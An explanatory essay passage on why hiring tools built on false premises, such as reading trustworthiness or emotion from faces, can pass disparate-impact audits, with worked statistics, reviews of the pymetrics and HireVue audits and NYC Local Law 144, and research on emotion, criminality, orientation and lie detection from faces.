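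For Narayanan, the main harm is that a hiring tool demeans candidates by making them perform for a machine and guess which tricks will work, even if it treats every race and gender alike. Narayanan adds that companies seldom use such tools to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them, and use them mostly for jobs in places like shops and call centres. The burden therefore falls on people with low incomes, which a fairness measure applied to one system at a time cannot detect. Candidates would not have to perform for a lottery, but a well-validated test could be just as degrading to sit, so this complaint is about how employers treat people and would still apply if the premise were true.

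Apart from the false claim, the most important difference between the tool and a lottery is that a lottery gives every applicant the same chance in each new draw. With the tool, an applicant's chances depend on her face, which is the same at every interview, so an applicant who is rejected once will probably be rejected again.

Not every false premise leads to a false claim about someone's character. The college that places students by an algebra test may be right about what each student knows, but it wrongly assumes that its remedial course teaches algebra. It says nothing false about the students, yet they still lose a term. The only complaint that fits both the college and the face-reading employer is that the stated reason for the decision does not hold. That complaint applies to every decision that depends on a false premise. It is a serious complaint against a court, a benefits office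 or a college that has promised to teach. Against a private employer it is weak unless something else supports it, such as wide use of the same tool or a false verdict on someone's character.

A false premise is therefore always an error, but it is a bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense only when the error is both systematic and unfair. The trustworthiness tool is biased in this sense even if it passes women and men at the same rate, because it repeatedly rejects the same people and labels them untrustworthy without evidence. A shopkeeper who once uses a balloon game to choose between two equally good applicants, and tells neither of them that it means anything, has probably wasted time but not shown bias.

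## Why can a system with a false premise pass a disparate-impact audit?

A disparate-impact audit compares only the selection rates of different groups, so software that picks people for bad reasons can pass if it picks from each group at similar rates.

### The four-fifths rule

US agencies judge the impact ratio by the four-fifths rule from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). They generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", their term for disparate impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, which just passes. If only 39 women advance, the ratio is 0.78, which fails.

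One applicant should not matter that much. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US law on job discrimination, has itself described the rule as "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, point out. Analysts therefore often add a test of statistical significance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, count adverse impact only where the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is also too large to put down to chance. They measure the gap with

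*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √( *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) )

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups together. Chance alone produces a *z* beyond 1.96 in either direction about one time in twenty. For 50 men and 39 women out of 100 each, *z* is about 1.6, so the gap could easily be luck. For 500 and 390 out of 1,000 each, it is nearly 5.

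### Choosing at random

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 400 of each could do it well. A tool advances 20 percent of each group at random, or 200 men and 200 women. The impact ratio is 1.0, the best possible result. But only 80 of each 200 are qualified, the same 40 percent as among all applicants, so the employer has learned nothing about who can do the job. The tool has also turned away 320 qualified men and 320 qualified women.

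(A real random draw would seldom give exactly 200 of each. With groups this large, the ratio would fall below 0.8 about one time in eighty. With 100 men and 100 women it would do so about two times in five, which is why the significance test is useful.)

Two other tools each advance 200 men and 200 women. The first advances only qualified people and the second only unqualified people, but both have the same ratio.

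| Result for each sex | Random tool | Faultless tool | Perverse tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| People advanced, out of 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Impact ratio | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qualified people among the 200 | 80 | 200 | 0 |
| Share of qualified applicants advanced (true-positive rate) | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| Share of unqualified applicants advanced (false-positive rate) | 20% | 0% | 33% |
| Correct decisions | 56% | 80% | 40% |

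An auditor who has only the selection rates cannot tell the three apart.

A more demanding auditor might compare error rates between groups, as ProPublica did with the COMPAS risk scores. This would not catch the random tool either, and the reason is general. Write *A* for "the tool advances this person", *Q* for "this person is qualified" and *g* for the person's group. Suppose the decision is independent of group and merit taken together, so that everyone has the same chance *s* of advancing:

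*P*(*A* | *g*, *Q*) = *P*(*A* | *g*, not *Q*) = *s*, for every group *g*.

The true-positive rate is *P*(*A* | *g*, *Q*), so it equals *s* in every group. The false-positive rate is *P*(*A* | *g*, not *Q*), so it also equals *s* in every group. The selection rate is an average of these two, weighted by how many people in the group are qualified:

*P*(*A* | *g*) = *s* · *P*(*Q* | *g*) + *s* · *P*(not *Q* | *g*) = *s*.

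Every group therefore has the same selection rate, and the impact ratio is *s*/*s* = 1. This holds whether or not the groups are equally qualified.

The words "taken together" matter because a tool's decisions can be unrelated to sex and unrelated to merit, each considered alone, and still treat qualified men and women differently. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, 400 of each are qualified, and the tool advances 160 qualified men, 40 unqualified men and 200 unqualified women. It advances 20 percent of each sex, 20 percent of qualified applicants and 20 percent of unqualified ones, but 40 percent of qualified men and no qualified women. The impact ratio is 1.0, but comparing error rates for men and women would reveal the difference.

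The proof also applies to decisions that aren't random. The hypothetical trustworthiness tool may reject the same people every time, but if the facial movements it measures are unrelated to sex and honesty taken together, so is any decision based only on those movements.

### Measures that would expose the tool

To find the fault, an auditor has to compare qualified people with unqualified people in the same group. With the random tool, both have a 20 percent chance of advancing, so being qualified makes no difference.

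Another way to see this is to compare the tool's precision with the base rate. Precision is the share of advanced applicants who are qualified, and the base rate is the share of all applicants who are. By Bayes' rule, precision for a tool that ignores group and merit is

*P*(*Q* | *A*, *g*) = *s* · *P*(*Q* | *g*) / *s* = *P*(*Q* | *g*),

which is exactly the base rate. The random tool has a precision of 40 percent against a base rate of 40 percent, while the faultless tool reaches 100 percent. Comparing precision between groups is much less helpful. If 40 percent of the men were qualified and 30 percent of the women, the random tool's precision would differ between them, but the difference would come from who applied.

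Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is easy to misread unless it is compared with what chance gives at the same selection rate, which here is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56. The random tool is right about 56 percent of applicants, which is slightly better than a coin toss but worse than rejecting everybody, which would be right 60 percent of the time.

All of these measures need a sound record of who is qualified, and employers rarely have one because they never see rejected applicants at work. They use something easier to get, such as supervisors' opinions. Suppose the supervisors judge faces much as the tool does, and rate 400 of the 1,000 men as good, including 160 of the 200 the tool advanced. The tool's apparent precision is now 80 percent, twice the apparent base rate of 40 percent, although only 80 of the 200 men it advanced are qualified. If the supervisors are just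 as wrong about women, the vendor can publish excellent figures for both fairness and accuracy, even though the tool has learned to predict supervisors' opinions rather than who is qualified.

### When the groups come out unequal

A tool based on a false premise can also treat groups differently. Suppose the trustworthiness tool marks people down for a facial movement that is more common among women, and it advances 250 men and 150 women, still without regard to merit. The impact ratio is 0.6, and the auditor reports adverse impact. The vendor drops the measurements that differ most between the sexes and retrains the model, which then advances 200 men and 200 women.

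The vendor has removed a real unfairness, since women now have the same chance as men of being picked. But the tool picks no better than before. It first picked 250 men, of whom 100 were qualified, and 150 women, of whom 60 were qualified. After the repair it picks 80 qualified men and 80 qualified women, so the total is still 160. The premise about faces is still false, but the audit no longer gives any warning of trouble.

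A sound test can fail the same audit. If a warehouse job requires lifting 40 kilograms, and 600 of 1,000 male applicants and 300 of 1,000 female applicants can do it, a perfect lifting test has an impact ratio of 0.5. Cognitive ability tests are the usual real example of selection tests with large racial gaps, but they are a less clear case because Brookings doubts that they work well. As Bommasani and colleagues note, a low ratio can prompt an investigation without showing that the employer broke the law.

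### New York's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has done this kind of audit within the past year. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The law's term is "bias audit", but Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, prefer "disparate impact audit" because the auditor measures only that kind of bias, and only for race and sex.

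The auditor calculates a rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations such as Asian women. If the tool selects people to advance, the rate is the selection rate. If the tool gives scores, the rate is the share of the group scoring above the median of the whole sample. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

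The employer must also tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). This nearly requires the employer to state the knowledge claim. An employer using the trustworthiness tool would tell candidates that the tool assesses trustworthiness and would publish the impact ratios, but the bias audit would not test whether that claim is true.

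Gerchick and colleagues collected every such audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, and none of the low ratios came from comparing men with women alone. In an earlier set of 13 reports, Wright and colleagues had found that 96 percent of 386 ratios were above 0.8. The two results are closer than they look, because an audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts it among the 53 percent.

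Missing data made many of the ratios doubtful. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditors lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated what would happen if all these applicants belonged to whichever group was under study. For a group with *a* known applicants, *b* of them selected, and *x* applicants of unknown race or sex, the selection rate could be anywhere from *b*/(*a* + *x*) to (*b* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). On that extreme assumption, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the applicants of unknown race or sex resembled the known ones, the figure was 28 percent.

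The law lets auditors use "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and 16 percent of these reports did so. Some auditors made up applicants' scores with a Python function that returns random numbers, much like the random tool in the invented example. Roughly half of any large group will then score above the median, so every impact ratio comes out near 1.0, whatever the hiring tool does. Other test data gave exactly equal selection rates for every group.

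Gerchick and colleagues also found vendors drawing broad conclusions from such figures. One vendor wrote that its audit had made sure its screening was "not influenced by any biases". One auditor stated whether tools had "passed", including tools for which it lacked demographic data on most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper. The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's telephone hotline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. DCI Consulting reports in *NY State Audits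 Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits and more careful ones, but the audits will still only count who advanced.

### Averages over many jobs

Local Law 144 also lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. DCI Consulting, which conducts many of these audits, states in one that its figures come from multiple employers. Pooling can hide even the group differences that the audit is supposed to find.

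Suppose a vendor screens 100 Black and 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs, and another 100 of each for finance jobs. It advances 60 Black and 40 white applicants for the warehouse jobs, and 40 Black and 60 white applicants for the finance jobs. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.67. When the two jobs are pooled, 100 of 200 applicants advance in each group, and the ratio is 1.0.

Bommasani and colleagues found a milder version of this in real data from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants through short online games. The games are meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust, altruism and planning. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees play from how random people in its database play. It then recommends applicants who play like the employees.

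The records covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Across all positions, the tool recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. When the researchers examined each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62 percent of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.32 percent. These figures are corrected for false alarms from testing hundreds of positions at once. Without that correction, the share for Black applicants would be 17.6 percent.

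The affected positions were popular and received 25.87 percent of all applications from Black applicants. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, misreported this as 26 percent of Black applicants, but 30.70 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one such position.

Testing each position separately is a better audit, but it still only compares selection rates between groups. Bommasani and colleagues state that they did not measure whether the games predict anything about work, and Stanford University (2026) adds that the researchers do not yet know why the tools are biased. The premise that play reveals fitness for a job might be false, or it might be true but current employees might be a poor model for new ones, and the impact ratios are consistent with either explanation.

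The researchers, who included Creel, also tested Creel and Hellman's earlier concern that shared software shuts the same people out everywhere. Among people who applied to ten positions, the tool rejected 4 percent from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the number of complete rejections matched chance.

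Pymetrics keeps a person's results for 330 days and reuses them for each new application, which helps explain why rejections cluster on the same people rather than falling at random. But consistent rejection could come from either a good test repeatedly assessing unsuitable people or a bad test repeating the same mistake. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so they could not tell which was happening.

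### What the auditors of pymetrics left out

Pymetrics had already passed an unusually thorough audit. Four computer scientists at Northeastern University examined its software in the summer of 2020, and *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes their work. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the paper, though they did not write or alter the methods and results in any material way. The company paid for the audit through a grant to the university before it saw the findings.

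The company claimed that every model it released had an impact ratio of at least 0.8 in testing. The auditors read the source code and confirmed that it calculated the ratio correctly and did not use race or sex to train the models. They then imagined how a client might cheat, by supplying data from employees of only one group, or by having one employee play the games 50 times and passing the results off as those of 50 people. They could not get a biased model past the checks, because every path through the code led to the four-fifths test.

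The auditors also looked at how pymetrics handled missing results, which it replaced with the median for all players. Some groups had more missing results than others, so this might have distorted the ratios. The auditors tried other ways of filling them in, and the model still met the four-fifths rule at the cutoffs the company normally used. They concluded that pymetrics had passed.

The auditors also stated what they had not examined. They had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule as the standard of fairness. They did not investigate whether the games measure human abilities, or "whether those capabilities map to job performance", because as computer scientists they considered such questions outside their expertise. In HR Brew's *What does an "audit" for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?*, Christo Wilson, who led the audit, said, "I don't feel entirely qualified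 to do that work." The company had shown the auditors a confidential presentation of its own validation studies, and they urged it to publish the results.

The company's promise about group outcomes was also narrower than it sounds, because the company tested its models on a reference group of past players, usually more than 10,000, with equal numbers from each protected group. Wilson and colleagues warned that they could not check whether these players resembled the applicants for a given job. Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact among real applicants. A mismatch between the two populations may partly explain this finding, although nobody has shown that it does.

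Later publicity left out such qualifications. In a public summary of another bias audit of the pymetrics assessments, Harver told applicants that the findings showed compliance with the audit requirements, "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased".

### HireVue's two reviews

HireVue, a video-interview company, hired one firm to review bias and another to review validity. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers the bias review, which ORCAA carried out in April and May 2020. It reviewed HireVue's ready-made assessments for people at the start of their careers, which score eight competencies, such as adaptability and dependability, from recorded answers and games. ORCAA did not review HireVue's custom assessments, which predict outcomes that a client chooses, such as sales or length of service.

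ORCAA considered validity to a limited extent. It found that the software accurately predicted the scores that trained human reviewers would have given, or that candidates would have got in psychometric tests. For the interviews, this means the software agreed with people who had watched the same kind of video, so if those people cannot judge dependability from a video, the software cannot either.

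When ORCAA reported, HireVue was still removing facial movement from its older models. The report lists this among the steps to make assessments work for all job seekers. It gives the concerns that candidates might feel uncomfortable and that the software might send people with head or face coverings to human reviewers more often. These concerns don't include whether facial movement reveals anything about competence.

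A company can also close a gap between groups without establishing what its scores mean. HireVue's software set aside about 5 percent of videos for human review because they contained too little to score. Very short answers, such as "I don't know", were a large part of the reason, and minority candidates gave them more often. HireVue checked that its training data included enough short answers and then let the software score them, which closed the gap. This was a reasonable response to unequal treatment, but it did not show how much anyone can learn about a person's adaptability from a three-word answer.

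HireVue's *IO Psychology Audit Executive Summary* (2020) shows that an outsider can examine such a claim in some detail. Richard Landers, a psychologist who studies employee selection, carried out the validity review. He took the assessments himself, questioned the company's psychologists and data scientists, and collected 983 pages of documents. He looked for several of the kinds of evidence that Jacobs and Wallach describe.

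For reliability, he reported on 181,610 video assessments that people had taken twice, on average 37 days apart. The correlation between the two scores averaged 0.72. For predictive validity, he cited 20 studies with an average correlation of 0.47 between scores and later outcomes. If that figure is right, the interviews predicted outcomes far better than the random tool, whose correlation would be about zero. But Landers complained that the documents did not describe the outcomes in enough depth, labelling them only as "job performance", "turnover" and the like.

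He also found no information on the reliability of the games meant to measure emotional intelligence. Nobody had compared Pulse, a game meant to measure impulse control, with any existing measure of it. In one study, a cosmetics retailer's sales rose after it adopted HireVue, but the study did not account for an improving economy. Some of the company's validity figures seemed to come from the same people whose data it had used to build the scoring.

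HireVue's personality game gives a score for emotional stability. Landers compared this score with an established questionnaire and found that it agreed more closely with the questionnaire's extraversion scale than with its emotional stability scale. He suggested that the score might be measuring extraversion. If so, an employer who used it to screen out emotionally unstable applicants might be rejecting quiet ones. Comparing pass rates between men and women would not have revealed this failure of discriminant validity.

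Landers would have learned little from such a comparison anyway, because HireVue adjusts its models until group differences are small. He called it "quite unsurprising" that the models then showed little adverse impact, given the company's "quite literal removal" of it.

His overall verdict was favourable. HireVue (2021) released it in April 2021 with his statement that its approach "reaches or exceeds industry standards". But he relied on the company's documents and warned that his conclusions were only as accurate as the information he received.

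Landers also accepted HireVue's way of deciding what counts as a correct score. To measure composure, for example, trained evaluators watch recorded answers and rate how composed each person seems, and the software learns to predict the average rating. HireVue discards any question for which the predictions aren't accurate enough. The evaluators agreed with one another less than Landers would have liked, with values between 0.48 and 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Even perfect agreement would show only that they had formed the same impression. It is a further premise that someone who seems composed in a recorded interview stays composed at work, and testing it requires watching people at work.

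## Which premises have been tested, and what was found?

Researchers have tested several premises behind face-reading software by comparing people's faces with a separate record of what they felt, did or admitted. A premise is false if tests that should have found the predicted connection did not. It is merely unsupported if the evidence for it would look the same whether or not it were true. Many premises have a strong and a weak version, and tests can refute the strong version without refuting the weak one.

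### Emotion from faces

The invented trustworthiness tool is based on the assumption that a face shows what someone feels. Microsoft once offered a product based on the same assumption, the Emotion API, which it said could detect anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in images of faces. The company described these emotions as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions".

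In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) examined this belief for all of these emotions except contempt. They drew on more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. A scowl is a reliable expression of anger if angry people usually scowl, and a specific one if people seldom scowl when they are not angry. Software infers anger from a scowl, so it needs specificity at least as much as reliability, and it needs both to hold across situations and cultures.

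Reliability was weak. A meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier research) of 47 studies and 3,599 people found that, on average, people made the expected face in 19 percent of emotional episodes, with a range of 15 to 25 percent across individual emotions. Barrett's estimate, published by the Association for Psychological Science, is that people scowl about 25 percent of the time when they are angry. People also scowl when they are not angry, and how they show anger varies between cultures and situations, and even within a single situation.

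Most studies did not record how often people make the expected face without feeling the emotion, so nobody can say how specific scowling is to anger. Suppose an applicant is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments of an interview and scowls in 25 of them. In the other 900 moments, she scowls 10 percent of the time because she is concentrating. Software that reports anger at every scowl would make 115 reports, of which 90 (78 percent) would be wrong, and it would miss 75 of the 100 angry moments.

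Many psychologists regarded the "Duchenne" smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a sign of real happiness. But in two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 fighters smiled this way in one study and 25 of 119 in the other. Facing an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

People's expressions match the expected ones much more closely when they are asked to pose an emotion, perhaps because they are acting out a shared stereotype. Professional actors' expressions vary more. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors responded to detailed scenarios covering 13 kinds of emotion, and only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions.

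The claim that these expressions are universal has had little direct testing. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had systematically measured spontaneous facial movements during emotion in small, remote societies. Researchers had mostly asked people there to interpret photographs. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpreted the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners call fearful as a threat.

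All this evidence is limited, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge, because no instrument measures anger directly. Researchers instead compare faces with people's own reports, with observers' judgements or with the event that was meant to cause the emotion. If these are poor measures of anger, the true connection between anger and scowling could be stronger than the figures suggest. But a vendor trying to show that its software works has no better measure of anger.

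Durán and Fernández-Dols followed their earlier meta-analysis with a new one, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021). They found that the full expected expression accompanied the emotion 13 percent of the time, or 23 percent if they also counted partial expressions. The intensity of the emotion correlated with the intensity of the expected expression at 0.30 on average. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

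*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It pointed out that the link was stronger than 76 percent of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of social and personality psychology, and up to 50 percent larger than the average effect in social psychology.

Both readings are defensible because they rest on different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable for a psychological theory, but it accounts for only 9 percent of the variation between people, which is very little to go on when judging one applicant. A LessWrong post, *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, similarly argues that both sides of the long dispute between Barrett and Ekman, the psychologist best known for defending universal expressions, can claim support because the correlations are above zero but below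 perfect.

Newer studies add detail to the earlier findings but don't reverse them. The best recent evidence for the premise concerns happiness. In *The portrait of Dorian Gray*, Straulino, Scarpazza and colleagues (2025) made people happy with comedy clips or videos of smiling faces and tracked their facial movements in three dimensions. Their spontaneous smiles were highly consistent, and were smaller and slower than posed ones. This suggests software might learn to tell a posed smile from a spontaneous one, though an applicant who smiles spontaneously may be embarrassed or just polite.

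Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), in *More than just smiling*, filmed 163 Dutch speakers describing times they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. Five emotions, including admiration and awe, had no characteristic facial movement among those the researchers could measure. For the other 17, the differences were small. For example, people turned their heads in 96 percent of the clips about interest, which was only 6 percent more likely than in the clips as a whole. The clearest case was amusement, where raised cheeks were 28 percent more likely than usual.

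Some failures occur because people do not show what they feel. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) analysed the faces of 24 people during the most critical driving condition, when a pedestrian crossed in front of an automated vehicle. The software mostly reported "neutral". The researchers checked the recordings and found no visible reactions that it had missed, so better image analysis would not have helped. Sadness may be similarly hard to see. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* found that people who reported more joy had more positive facial scores, but reports of sadness did not correlate significantly with negative scores.

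Other failures occur when a person's expression resembles that of a different state. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), users described their own state while software classified their expressions. The software classified their expression as disgust in five of the eight cases where they reported paying attention. The sample is tiny, but the mistake is alarming for job interviews, where applicants spend much of the time paying attention.

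The strong premise, that each of these emotions has a facial expression that software can use to identify it in anyone, is false on the present evidence, although faces do carry some information about some emotions. A vendor who relies on this weaker premise has to show that the information is good enough for the particular use and the people concerned. *Mismatching Expressions*, for instance, found differences between the expressions of autistic and non-autistic people that varied from one part of the face to another.

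### Criminality and sexual orientation from faces

Inferring lasting traits from faces is much older than inferring passing emotions. According to Andrews and colleagues, the Babylonians read facial features as omens of a person's future, and Aristotle also practised physiognomy. The Greek physician Galen objected that physiognomists noticed that men with hairy chests were hot-tempered but never looked for the cause. In the eighteenth century, Georg Christoph Lichtenberg asked whether, if a flat nose meant malice, pressing someone's nose flat would make him malicious. In 1940, William Sheldon was still sorting people by body shape to predict criminality and leadership. Physiognomy lost most of its public support with the fall of Nazi Germany, but in 1960 a former Nazi scientist and a British eugenicist founded *Mankind Quarterly*, a journal that kept publishing eugenics research.

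In *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy*, Jaeger, Evans and colleagues (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 2,624 Dutch people, and 52 percent at least slightly agreed that a stranger's passport photo reveals something about personality. Yet Jaeger and colleagues report that people's impressions of trustworthiness, intelligence and similar traits from faces have shown little or no accuracy. If a vendor's training labels come from people judging such traits from faces, the labels are likely to be inaccurate too.

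The researchers who revived the idea with machine learning mostly avoided such labels. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang (2016) trained four kinds of model on fewer than 2,000 identity photographs of Chinese men, some of whom had criminal records. The best model, a neural network, told the two groups apart with 89.5 percent accuracy. Wu and Zhang had expected to refute physiognomy, but instead reported evidence that criminality could be inferred from faces, "free of any biases of subjective judgments of human observers".

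Using identity photographs removed some differences in camera and lighting but left other differences between the groups. Wu and Zhang published only three example images from each group. Andrews and colleagues observe that the criminals in them looked older and gloomier and seemed to wear black T-shirts, while the other men were smiling and wore white collars and suit jackets. A model could separate these men by their clothes. Six pictures are too few to establish that the whole collection differed in this way, but the possibility undermines the conclusion. The men's expressions might also differ because being convicted makes people unhappy, not because of an inborn tendency to crime.

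A later study by Kabir and colleagues shows how much the source of a photograph can matter. They reported 89.5 percent accuracy at sorting faces in pictures from the web into "normal", "drug addicted", "autistic" and "criminal", but did not explain how they had labelled the pictures. Andrews and colleagues suspect that the labels were the search terms used to find them. Searching for criminals mostly brings up mugshots, so the model may have learned to recognise mugshots. Every person the paper showed as an example of autism appeared to have a chromosomal disorder such as Down syndrome, which is a different condition.

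Andrews and colleagues also argue that Wu and Zhang had too few images to rule out overfitting, where a model memorises chance details of its training data. This objection is weaker, because testing a model on photographs it has never seen is a standard way to detect overfitting. That test can't show whether the model relies on clothing, though, because if the criminals in the training photographs wear T-shirts, so do the criminals in the test photographs.

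Wu and Zhang replied to their critics by accusing them of the base-rate fallacy, which means ignoring how rare something is. They complained that people had wrongly taken the study to mean that such software would work in practice. Suppose a test correctly classifies 90 percent of convicted people and 90 percent of everyone else, and 1 person in 100 has a conviction. Among 10,000 people, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 990, so 11 of every 12 people it flags have no conviction. This is a good argument against using the software, but it does not address the objection about clothing and expression, which concerns whether the model detected criminality at all.

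Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang (2018) used a similar design to study sexual orientation and drew more ambitious conclusions. They collected photographs from online profiles, used a neural network to turn each face into a list of numerical features, and trained a second model to predict from these whether the person was gay or straight. The second model was right for 81 percent of men and 71 percent of women, making it more accurate than human judges. A separate model rated how feminine each face looked. By that measure, gay men's faces were more feminine than straight men's, and lesbians' faces were more masculine than straight women's.

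Wang and Kosinski connected this to the prenatal hormone theory, which holds that unusual exposure to hormones such as testosterone in the womb influences both sexual orientation and face shape. Their preprint claimed "strong support" for the theory. After the journal's editors intervened, the published article called the results "consistent with" it.

However, people choose their own profile pictures, and gay and straight people may choose differently. In a follow-up analysis, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that the groups' photos differed in glasses, make-up and facial hair, and most of all in head tilt and camera angle. Photographing a face from below makes the jaw look wider, so a difference in camera angle can look like a difference in bone structure.

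Andrews and colleagues add that the femininity comparison was circular, because any model that can separate gay from straight faces will show one group deviating from the norm. That seems too strong, since the faces could have differed in a way unrelated to femininity, and the rating would then have shown no gap. But the rating was based on the same photographs, so make-up and camera angle could have affected it too.

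Twin studies had already cast doubt on the strongest form of the hormone theory, which holds that conditions in the womb alone determine sexual orientation. Andrews and colleagues cite research in which 52 percent of gay men's identical twins were also gay, compared with 22 percent of fraternal twins and 11 percent of genetically unrelated brothers. Fraternal twins share a womb too, so the difference between identical and fraternal twins suggests that genes also matter. These figures don't rule out some hormonal influence, and Wang and Kosinski could not have measured any such influence from their photographs.

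In 2024 Kosinski responded to the criticism about photographs by trying, with Wang and Poruz Khambatta, to predict political views from faces while controlling for grooming, posture and expression. The correlation between predicted and self-reported views was 0.22, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. The model relied mainly on the eyebrows, nostrils, outer lips and edge of the jaw. Andrews and colleagues note that the proportions of these parts change most when someone tips their head forward, and that telling students to keep their chin at 90 degrees to the body is unlikely to keep them all still. They recommend using a bite bar to hold the jaw in place. Without such an experiment, head tilt is a plausible but unproven explanation.

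The researchers in these studies suppose that a trait and a face have a common biological cause, and predict that a model will therefore infer the trait from photographs better than chance. When the model does, they take this as proof of the cause. But clothes or camera angles would also let a model beat chance, so the result does not show which explanation is correct. A study that tried to infer personality from photographs used the same reasoning. Andrews and colleagues dispute how the researchers interpreted the patterns the models found, not whether the patterns were real.

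They also hold that only biological evidence about mechanisms could support a shared biological cause. This is fair for the causal theory, but the weaker claim that fixed facial features correlate with a trait needs less evidence. Researchers could test that claim by photographing everyone in the same clothes with the head fixed, then checking whether the model still works on new people.

Self-chosen photographs carry information about sexual orientation, which is not very surprising, but the claim that face shape reveals it is unsupported. The claim that faces reveal an inborn criminal tendency is also unsupported, and it is harder to test because a conviction depends partly on police, courts and laws.

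### Deception from video

People are poor at spotting lies. One large meta-analysis found that they recognised 61 percent of truthful messages and 47 percent of deceptive ones, barely better than guessing. Supporters of automated lie detection argue that software can do better because it catches movements too brief or slight for people to notice. Their two usual theories are that liars leak emotions they are trying to hide and that liars hold their faces and heads unusually still. Either may be true, but a vendor who relies on both can explain almost any facial behaviour after the fact.

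In *Detecting deception using machine learning with facial expressions and pulse rate*, Tsuchiya, Hatano and Nishiyama (2023) studied lie detection for use in remote job interviews. They recorded people giving deliberately false descriptions of images, and trained a model to detect the lies from facial and head movements, eye movements and pulse. Andrews and colleagues report that its accuracy was high, but that the study had only four participants. PsyPost's *Decoding lies with AI* described the results as possible groundwork for future studies. Four participants are too few to support much more than that, because a model can learn how those four behave when a researcher asks them to lie without learning anything that applies to other people.

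*Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (Suen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger study of 121 real job applicants who had just recorded video interviews for a Taiwanese company. The applicants filled in a confidential questionnaire about how much they had honestly promoted themselves, honestly defended themselves, invented things or hidden things. The researchers then trained a model to predict these four scores from face and head movements. The predicted and reported scores had correlations of 0.89 to 0.96.

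Those figures probably overstate how well the model works. Suen and colleagues cut each interview into 11 overlapping five-minute clips, each sharing four minutes with the next, and randomly split the data into training and test sets. If they split the clips rather than the applicants, as their description suggests, nearly every applicant in the test set was also in the training set, and the model could do well by recognising the person.

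They also tried the model on 30 new applicants, which is a far better test. The correlations fell to between 0.53 and 0.72. For 30 experienced recruiters, who each rated three of the same videos, the correlations were between −0.26 and 0.15. This is the best evidence so far that videos of applicants contain information relevant to deception. With 30 applicants, though, an observed correlation of 0.53 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.75.

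The model predicts how much deception people admit to, which may differ from how much they practised. Some applicants are more candid on questionnaires than others, and the same candour might affect how they behave on camera. Suen and colleagues tried to check the questionnaire by comparing its answers with applicants' personality scores, but those scores came from software that had analysed the applicants' faces, so the check assumes much of what they needed to show. The model also does not identify individual lies, because it gives each person a score for the whole interview.

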